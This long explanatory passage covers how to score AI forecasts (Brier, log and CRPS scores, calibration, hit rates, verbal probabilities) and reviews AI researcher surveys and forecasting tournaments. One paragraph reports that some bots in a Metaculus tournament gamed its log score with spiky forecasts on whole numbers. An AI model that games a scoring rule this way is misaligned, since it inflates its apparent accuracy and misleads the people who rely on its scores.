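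A base rate is usually a better reference than 50%. In Brier's example it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecasters scored 0.19 on the original doubled scale. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, but nobody could have known the 30% in advance. Saying 20% every time, based on past weather, would have scored 0.44.

The choice of reference forecast can change the skill score a lot. Three events in the five-item list happened, and a constant reference of 60% gives the forecasts a skill of 0.24. About a third of the questions in a recent Metaculus tournament resolved yes, and a constant reference of 33% gives the same forecasts a skill of 0.42. An author who picks the reference afterwards can therefore pick one that makes the forecasts look better.

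For AI milestones, two other reference forecasts are often harder to beat. One is that nothing will change, and the other is that the current trend will continue, like the straight line through the GDPval scores in the office-work example. Individual forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament did not beat either. The participants' median forecast did somewhat better than "no change" but did not beat the trend.

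A market price is even harder to beat. ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting systems, gives some of its forecasters a current market price along with the question. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that 442 of these 527 forecasters scored worse than the price. None clearly beat it, after allowing for the few that would do so by luck.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. A forecaster can sometimes gain by reporting a probability slightly different from the one they believe, because the outcome changes the reference's score as well as their own. The gain shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows. There is no such gain when Brier scores are compared with a 50% reference, because that reference always scores 0.25.

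Comparing people who answered different questions is more difficult. Metaculus' Peer score avoids the problem by comparing each forecast with everyone else's on the same question. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty instead, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that each adjustment adds uncertainty. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result.)

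### Calibration and discrimination

A good score requires discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

Forecasters can tell likely events from unlikely ones and still give inaccurate probabilities. Brier reports on 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. When the forecasters gave less than a 20% chance of rain, it rained 7% of the time, and rain became steadily more frequent as the forecast probability rose. But when they gave 80% or more, it rained only half the time. This overestimate is fairly easy to correct, because a reader who knows the forecasters' record can treat their 90% as 50%.

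Calibrated forecasts are less useful without discrimination, the ability to separate likely outcomes from unlikely ones. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, 100 cardinals are eligible to become pope. One forecaster gives each of them a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred is elected. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster looks badly calibrated, because one in five of the 10% predictions came true instead of one in ten. But the second forecast is more useful to anyone who wants to know who will be pope.

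The Brier score gets this right. If a grader groups together the forecasts with the same probability, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between how often each group's events happened and the overall rate. Uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the overall rate. In the papal example it is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 for both forecasters. The first forecaster's miscalibration and discrimination are both zero, so the score is 0.0099. The second scores lower, at 0.0005 − 0.0019 + 0.0099 = 0.0085, because the gain in discrimination is larger than the loss in calibration.

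A grader can only check these abilities roughly on a short list. The probabilities in the five-item list add up to 2.7 and three events happened, so the forecaster's probabilities were not obviously too high or too low overall. To check discrimination, a grader can pair each event that happened with each one that didn't. The event that happened had the higher probability in five of the six pairs. The exception is the pair in which the event given 0.3 happened and the event given 0.6 didn't.

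### Numbers and dates

Many AI forecasts are about a quantity, such as next year's top benchmark score, or about a date. A forecaster can give a whole range of values with a probability for each, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades the whole range. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the answer is z or less, and x the answer:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ x])² dz

The bracket equals 1 when z is at least x, and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for a yes-or-no question at every possible threshold ("will the score be 60 or less?", "61 or less?"). The result is in the same units as the answer, and for a forecast of a single number it is the size of the error.

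The trend line in the office-work example pointed to a GDPval score of about 63% in late April 2026, but OpenAI published 84.9%. Here is how three forecasts centred on 63% would have scored, with their scores if the trend had been exactly right:

| Forecast | CRPS if the answer is 84.9 | CRPS if the answer is 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 63 | 21.9 | 0 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 10 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
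| Bell curve, standard deviation 20 | 13.4 | 4.7 |

The forecaster who admitted more doubt lost less when the trend failed, and paid a small price when it held.

To score a date forecast by hand, you take the forecast probability at the end of each year that the milestone has happened by then, subtract 1 if it has or 0 if it hasn't, and square the result. The score is the sum of these squares. Suppose a milestone happens in 2030, and two forecasters each gave that year 20%. The first put the remaining 80% on 2029 and the second put it on 2027. The first was wrong about one year-end and scores 0.8² = 0.64 years. The second was wrong about three and scores 1.92 years. A log score that uses only the probability of the correct year gives both 1.61, although the first was much closer.

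Metaculus scores numerical questions with a log score, which depends on how much probability the forecaster placed around the answer. In its spring 2026 tournament, some bots exploited this on questions whose answers had to be whole numbers. *FutureEval spring results*, Metaculus' analysis of the tournament, describes forecasts with a spike at every whole number and nothing in between, which raised the bots' scores without making them more accurate. Human forecasters had no practical way to draw these forecasts on the website. Gneiting and Raftery had described the same trick in a 2005 forecasting competition, and noted that it does not work under scores based on cumulative probabilities, such as the CRPS.

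### Deadlines and early predictions

A prediction that something will happen by 2030 can come true in 2027, but it can't fail until 2030 is over. Grading only the settled predictions therefore overstates the success rate. Suppose a list gives each of ten milestones a 50% chance of happening by 2030, and three have happened by the end of 2027. All three settled predictions came true, which makes the author look far too cautious, but the final count could still be three out of ten.

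The safest approach is to grade each item only at its original deadline, even if the answer is known earlier. Metaculus, which averages a forecaster's score over the life of a question, handles a related problem by scoring the days left after an early resolution as zero and including them in the average. Without this rule, someone asked whether a new person would land on the Moon before 2030 could improve their score by predicting almost 100% at the start, when the question can only resolve as yes, and switching to a low number near the end.

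Forecasts that give a probability for each year are easier to grade early. If the milestone hasn't happened by the end of 2027, the grader can then score the probabilities for 2026 and 2027 and leave the later ones open. This is also fair to forecasters whose dates were too early. A prediction of "by 2027" is false if the milestone happens in 2028, but yearly probabilities show how far off the forecaster was.

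Forecasters often ask for credit for being "right in direction", but that credit only means something if other forecasters expected the opposite. Version B of the office-work question resolved no, although the best Remote Labor Index score rose. A record score can't fall, so everyone who expected any progress got the direction right. In such cases it is better to record the size of the error, as graders of AI scenarios do when they estimate how fast events moved compared with the predicted pace.

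### Lists without probabilities

Most published lists of predictions contain only statements of what will happen. They are usually scored by hit rate, the share of predictions that came true. The weaknesses of this measure have been known since the nineteenth century.

In 1884, a US Army sergeant named Finley published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how, within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that saying "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley had predicted 100 tornadoes, of which 28 appeared. Another 23 appeared where he had predicted none.

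Finley's critics then proposed better measures. Gilbert subtracted the successes that random guessing would produce, which gives 0.216 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had predicted (28 of 51) and subtracted the share of quiet occasions on which he had predicted one (72 of 2,752), which gives 0.523. Both scores are well above zero, so Finley had some skill, although a smaller share of his forecasts were correct than if he had always predicted no tornado.

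Authors rarely list the AI milestones they don't expect, so a typical list of predictions is like Finley's record with only the 100 tornado warnings left in. Readers can see that 28 warnings came true, but not that he missed 23 tornadoes. An author can therefore get a high hit rate by predicting only what is nearly certain.

Hit rates also don't measure confidence. If every probability above 50% counts as a "yes", the five-item list has three hits out of five. A forecast of 51% instead of 90% on the first item would have given the same hit rate.

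Some graders give half credit for a partly correct prediction. An author with four hits, three partial hits and three misses has a hit rate of 40%, 55% or 70%, depending on whether a partial hit counts as zero, half or one. Publishing all three figures is best. Partial hits usually mean the original wording was vague, so readers should know how many there were.

### What "likely" means

To apply the Brier or log score to predictions worded as "likely" or "probably", the grader has to turn the words into numbers. Official scales use different numbers. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several scales: "likely" means 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% in the IPCC's climate reports and 60–90% at NATO.

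Individuals differ much more. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025) found that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One put it at 8 slopes in 100. The researchers suggest that even a 10% chance of an avalanche may seem high to forecasters. Someone writing about an AI catastrophe might also call a 10% chance "likely".

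Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes a quiz on phrases that express probability, taken by over 5,000 people. "Realistic possibility" produced the widest spread of answers, although British officials use it to mean 40–50%.

Readers follow a published scale more closely when its numbers appear next to the words. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. They measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. The overlap averaged 32% when people saw only the words, and 66% when the numbers stood in brackets next to them. A link to a table, or numbers that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, helped much less.

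The probability assigned to a word like "likely" has a large effect on the score. When a "likely" event doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.36 if the word was converted to 60% and 0.81 if it was converted to 90%. A grader should fix the conversion before checking any outcomes, then repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities. If an author scores well only at one end of the range, the predictions are too vague to support a verdict. Better still, the grader can ask the author for probabilities before the outcomes are known.

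### Who grades, and what to leave out

Forecasters often grade their own predictions, as the team behind the annual State of AI Report does. They know best what they meant, but they have an incentive to grade generously. Two outside graders working separately provide a better check, because their disagreements show which predictions are unclear.

The percentage of items on which two graders agree can mislead in the same way as Finley's 96.6%. Two graders who each mark 70% of items as true, without reading them, would agree on 58% of the list by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they actually agree on 80%, their agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect.

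Some questions have no fair answer, and Metaculus doesn't score them. It calls a question ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it if events overturn one of its assumptions. This isn't rare, even when professionals write the questions. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 bot tournament.

Leaving out an item can change the score substantially. In the five-item list, if the forecaster persuades the grader that the 0.6 prediction was void, the Brier score improves from 0.182 to 0.138. Graders should decide which items are void before calculating any scores, ideally without knowing the probabilities. They should also report how many items they dropped and what the score would have been if those items had counted as misses.

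### Why fifty predictions can be worth two

A list of fifty AI predictions may be a less thorough test than it looks, because many of the items could depend on the same thing, such as whether the next generation of models is much better than the last. If it is, the predictions about coding, mathematics, office work and revenue could come true together.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI progress is fast over the next two years. If it is fast, each of the fifty milestones has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is slow, each has a 10% chance. An honest forecaster who can't tell which it will be says 50% for everything and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler assumes progress will be fast and says 90% for everything. If progress is fast, about 45 of the 50 milestones happen and the gambler scores about 0.09. If it is slow, the gambler scores about 0.73. The gambler's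 expected score is 0.41, much worse than the honest forecaster's, but the gambler still has about a 50% chance of getting the better score.

Statisticians have a standard formula for how many independent tests a set of linked ones is worth. If n items all have the same correlation, ρ, with each other, then

effective number of items = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correlation in this example is 0.64, so the fifty items are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.2 reduces fifty items to 4.6, and one of 0.1 reduces them to 8.5. Longer lists barely help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, even a thousand predictions are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. In real lists, the correlation varies between pairs of predictions and nobody knows the true values in advance, but the formula shows roughly how much a grader should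 discount a long list.

Some forecasters do gamble in this way. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who chose answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. They also describe how a forecaster in 2024 could have treated the result of the US presidential election as certain and answered every question about 2025 accordingly. A prize for first place encourages bold forecasts even under a proper scoring rule, which rewards honesty on average. The winner of a large contest is therefore likely to have been both good and lucky.

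One remedy is to give linked questions less weight, as Metaculus does in its tournaments. A grader of a published list can group items that depend on the same development, average within each group, and then average across the groups. Paleka and colleagues also recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. The forecasts must start at different times so that a single surprise doesn't affect them all.

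### Quiet years and short records

Predictions that little will change are often successful. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the "no change" rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

Forecasters who underestimate the risk of a rare event can score well until it happens. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year, which will take 50 years on average to arrive. Until then, people who say 2% have a worse record than people who say almost zero, although 2% is correct.

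Suppose one group of forecasters correctly puts the annual risk of a catastrophe at 2%, and a second group puts it at 0.1%. There is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe, and the second group will then have the better score under both the log and Brier rules. When a catastrophe happens, the log rule penalises the second group by 3.0 more than the first, which cancels out the lead it gains over 156 quiet years. Under the Brier rule, the extra penalty cancels out 94 quiet years. A 2% risk means one catastrophe every 50 years on average, so both rules give the correct forecast the better score in the long run, but a reader with ten years of data will probably pick the wrong group.

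To judge a forecaster on rare events, it helps to look at many different events that the forecaster considered unlikely. If someone gave 2% to each of 200 unrelated events, about four should have happened, and a record with none or with fifteen would suggest poor calibration. A run of years in which no rare event happened is less useful, because it can't settle whether the forecaster was right.

A short record has the same weakness with ordinary events. In the five-item list, the skill would have been 0.59 instead of 0.27 if the event with a 30% chance hadn't happened. Longer lists help, but not as quickly as people may expect. If a hundred people each predict twenty even-odds events by tossing a coin, about six of them will get at least fourteen right, and readers are more likely to hear about those six than about the rest.

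Even a well-run tournament can have too few questions to show which forecasters are better. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions. The professionals were ahead by 1.25 points per question, on a scale based on the log score, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.37 points behind to 4.87 ahead. If the gap and the variation in scores stayed the same, the interval would exclude zero only after more than 800 questions. A year earlier, 93 questions had been plenty because the professionals were ahead by 20 points.

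## Surveys of AI researchers

Too few of any one person's predictions about human-level AI have been resolved to measure that person's accuracy, so several researchers have collected predictions from many people and looked for patterns in them.

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala analysed 257 AI predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from literature from the 1950s onwards. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a time for the arrival of AI with roughly human abilities, and Armstrong and Sotala assigned each of these a single date. They found no evidence for the popular belief that people predict AI will arrive shortly before their own deaths. Another popular belief is that AI is always predicted to be 15 to 25 years away, and this was the most common prediction among both experts and non-experts.

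They also concluded that experts' dates looked just like non-experts' dates, and like predictions that had failed. If that were right, a forecaster would have little reason to give an AI researcher's date more weight than a journalist's.

### A misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, had used the same data for other work. She pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the published database had no column showing who was an expert.

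The database had eight columns for how each person arrived at a prediction, including one for "expert authority". This label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts that Armstrong and Sotala had reported. But it seems to mean that a prediction relied on an expert's intuition without further argument. Experts who gave reasons were therefore counted as non-experts, while a journalist who relied on an expert's opinion counted as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error. Their 2014 paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh also reported no difference between experts and non-experts, and the claim is unreliable there too.

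Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The clustering persists in the first three groups, although Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse. People trying to build general AI expected it about as soon as futurists did, and sooner than other AI researchers did. The table can't show which group is more accurate, because it contains no outcomes.

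The finding that predictions disagree widely also holds up. The dates differ by about a century, so many must be wrong by decades whatever happens. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) adds that the average could still be informative, and that the cluster of predictions around 20 years ahead is weak evidence of a bias.

Collections of published predictions are also biased, because people who predict early dates are more likely to publish them. AI Impacts estimated that this publication bias makes the median less than a decade too early, and that asking groups who are optimistic about AI makes it earlier by around another two decades. A survey can avoid publication bias by asking everyone in a defined group the same question.

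### The AI Impacts surveys

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an early survey of this kind, found that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts has since run the longest series of such surveys. It invites people who have published at leading AI conferences and has kept nearly all its questions the same since 2016.

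Its main question is when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A separate question asks when machines could do the same for every occupation. Here are the dates by which the combined answers reached a 50% chance:

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
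| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 37 between the first two surveys. Most of that drop was due to the passing of time, since the forecast date moved only two years earlier. The date then moved 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The release of ChatGPT in the meantime is an obvious explanation, but AI Impacts also invited researchers from six publication venues instead of two. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the combined forecast in 2023 gave a 10% chance of machines that can do every task by 2027.

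AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and released the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

### Checking the milestones

The 2016 respondents also gave dates for 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Seven years later, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the median dates with what had happened. He counted six milestones as early and six as late. The respondents had predicted that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023, which Alexander graded as exactly right. Only one milestone, beating the best human players at Angry Birds, had missed the date by which respondents were 90% sure it would happen.

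Alexander graded the list in 2023, too early for this result to show excellent calibration. The six milestones that came early all had a median date of 2026, but so did nine others that hadn't happened and couldn't yet be late. Some of the longest-range predictions have also turned out badly since then. The median date for proving new theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066, but AI had solved hundreds of open mathematics problems by October 2026.

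The 2022 survey repeated the questions. When Alexander graded the new answers in 2023, nine milestones had come early. None could have been late yet, because the earliest median date on the new list was 2024. Worryingly, eight of the nine came before the respondents thought there was even a 10% chance. If their 10% dates were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever come that early.

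AI had already reached some of these milestones when the researchers answered. One was playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, which the 2022 respondents predicted for 2027. All three judges who checked the milestones agreed that a program called Pluribus met this one in 2019, when it beat professional players, including a World Series of Poker champion. The respondents predicted 2025 for sorting unfamiliar objects into classes and for writing simple algorithms in Python, both of which AI had done in 2021.

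Respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something that had already happened, and so read the question as asking for something harder. Alexander tested this explanation using five more milestones, which hadn't been met when the researchers answered. The judges decided that ChatGPT met them when it came out about three months after the survey ended, whereas the researchers' median answers ranged from four to ten years.

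The misses are not independent, since a single product was behind five of them, but the respondents were also poor at ordering the milestones. The correlation between how soon they expected each one and how soon it happened was only 0.1 to 0.2. In both surveys, Angry Birds was among the milestones they expected soonest.

Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a distance that sounds reasonable for an easy or a hard problem, instead of working out a date. If so, the same answer can look accurate in one survey and badly wrong in the next. To test this, he compared the forecasts from 2016 and 2022. Someone who believed in a fixed date would give the same year both times, while someone who always says "ten years" would give a date six years later in the second survey. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two.

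The dates support part of this explanation. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away, and in 2022, 16 of them were exactly five years away. Researchers with a detailed model of each task would be unlikely to give the same round number so often. But the respondents seem to have chosen a smaller round number as AI improved.

The largest miss is probably in the December 2024 survey. The median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI seems to have solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

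A median of 2054 is compatible with some chance of success by 2026. Someone who gives even odds by 2054, and thinks the chance is the same every year, gives success by September 2026 about a 4% chance. Events with a 4% chance sometimes happen, and Todd chose this one for an essay about how people underestimated AI. If the solution is correct, it is still strong evidence that these respondents misjudged how AI for mathematics was developing, particularly alongside the 2022 results. The survey was also less useful because its answers were well over a year old before forecasters could read them.

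### One event, two dates

AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways, which *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings. Under the first, respondents give the year by which an event has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and under the second, they give the chance that it happens within a certain number of years. AI Impacts assigns each respondent one framing at random, so the two groups should give matching answers if wording doesn't matter.

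Researchers gave inconsistent forecasts depending on whether they were asked for a year or a probability. Alexander gives an example from 2016 about AI classifying images. Researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% said 2020, four years away. Others, asked for the probability by 2026, ten years away, also said 50%.

The gap between tasks and occupations is much larger, at 77 years in 2016 and 69 in 2023. In all three surveys, the date for occupations was much later than the date for tasks, when it should be the same or earlier. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too.

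One possible reason is that the question about all occupations followed several about particular ones, which may have led people to think about the hardest jobs. Alexander's explanation is that many respondents had never thought about the question in those terms. People who build vision systems or robot arms don't need a view on when all work could be automated, so they form one on the spot, and small cues can change it.

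Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for tasks moved by 14 years. In 2023, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by 69 years. A forecaster who quotes only "2047", the 2023 date for tasks, therefore omits the larger of the two differences.

The wording of probabilities can matter even more. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace mentions an experiment in which other researchers changed a question about the chance of human extinction. The new version gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". People's answers were almost a million times lower. Grace replies that this result has appeared only once as far as she knows, and that nobody has shown that the lower answers are more accurate. The survey's own questions about extinction or similarly bad outcomes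 were much less sensitive to wording, with medians of 5% or 10% in 2023.

A survey's forecast also depends on how the analyst processes the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives only three combinations of a year and a probability. To get a group forecast, the analyst has to fit a curve through each person's three points and then combine the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at 90%, 20% and 10%. The average is 40% but the median is 20%, so a group forecast based on averages will reach 50% sooner than one based on medians.

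*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked AI researchers when all occupations would be automated. The median answers were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. The combined forecast from the same survey reached a 50% chance after 122 years.

Adamczewski combines the answers about tasks and occupations and reports a range. For the 2023 survey, this gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Unlike a single year, the range reflects the disagreement between answers to two versions of nearly the same question.

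### Who chooses to answer

In 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take a survey: everyone it could contact who had published at any of six conferences and journals. It offered $50 and sent several reminders, and 15% took part.

A low response rate is a problem if the people who answer have different views from those who don't. Suppose half of all researchers expect human-level AI within 30 years, and they are twice as likely to answer as the other half. Two thirds of the respondents will then expect it in that time, and a larger sample won't correct the bias. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) raised this objection about the questions on risk, suggesting that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey.

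Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people didn't know there would be questions about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. She also looked at respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate for the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as everyone else's, so enthusiasts for AI safety didn't produce that figure.

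These checks are good evidence that the mix of people who took part didn't skew the risk figure. They are weaker evidence about the dates, because researchers who are excited about AI progress may be more likely to respond even if they care little about AI risk. AI Impacts found that people who did their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher and expected human-level AI earlier, so a more representative sample would probably have given a somewhat earlier date. Women also responded less often, at about two thirds of the average rate, but made up only around a tenth of the researchers invited.

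Whom a survey invites can affect its results more than who replies. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) reported that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

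Anthropic's staff know more about AI than most people, which is a reason to listen to them. They also chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress, and many of them do the kind of work that AI is already good at. The survey can't show which of these explains their answers. Armstrong's regrouped table has the same problem, since the people most confident that general AI was near had chosen to work on it.

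### Using a median

Grace acknowledges that experts' predictions are inconsistent and should be treated only as rough estimates. Their answers differ so much that the typical researcher must be far off, although the combined forecast could still be good.

A well-run survey can measure the spread of informed belief. The answers show that some people who work in AI worry about human extinction, but they don't establish that 5% is the right probability. The median forecast of 2047 for human-level AI is likewise good evidence that many researchers take its arrival by mid-century seriously, but poor evidence for that particular date.

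The spread of answers is often more useful to a forecaster than the median because it shows how strongly experts disagree. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025, on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave at most 30%. Someone starting from a survey should look at the answers to each wording of a question, keep a wide range of dates, and check when the researchers answered, because a model released since then may already have done some of the things they were asked to predict.

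## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

People who enter a forecasting tournament spend weeks or months on a fixed set of questions, and the organisers reward accuracy. The researchers in AI Impacts' surveys, by contrast, answered quickly and got no reward for accuracy. Tournaments can include superforecasters as well as specialists, which helps to separate skill at forecasting from knowledge of AI.

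### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasting threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of discussion, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether the best short-term forecasters held a particular view of the long-term risks.

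Participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025. By then language models had scored far higher than either group expected on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. Here are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

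| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, the four ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be very strong evidence for the experts' view of AI. But all four outcomes resulted from better language models, so the combined ratio is much lower and could be as low as 3 or 4.

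The expert group was also very small on at least one AI question. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* shows that only five AI specialists gave a probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas.

Forecasts about climate technology, unlike those about AI, overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.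 The AI results alone therefore can't show whether the AI experts understood their subject better or whether experts in general tend to expect more progress.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring at the third percentile of participants.

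Individual participants did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or continuing the current trend. Many questions were about quantities that change slowly, which helped both rules.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but that wasn't enough to beat the trend. A median cancels errors that point in different directions. If one forecast is 20 points too high and another is 20 points too low, the median can still be about right. It can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, and most participants expected AI to progress too slowly.

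The Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by short-term accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. Scores on the first 38 questions are therefore almost no help in choosing between a forecaster who thinks AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity and one who thinks it is a serious danger.

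More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the five AI specialists gave it 9%. For 2100 the figures are proportionally much closer, at 75% and 87%, so the two groups disagree mainly about how soon AGI will arrive.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A single tournament records what people thought at one point in time. In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the same people answer new questions about once a month. It is due to continue through 2028. The panel began with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, people who work in the AI industry and AI policy specialists.

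Experts from different professions gave surprisingly similar forecasts in the first three rounds. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The public disagreed with the experts more often than the experts disagreed with each other, and expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the questions.

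Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has compared several of its forecasts with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* adds a forecast of AI systems' 80% time horizon, which the research organisation METR measures. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with an 80% success rate.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
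|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
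| Time horizon at 80% success | Medians for the end of 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most panellists: about 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to solve nearly all of FrontierMath by the end of 2030.

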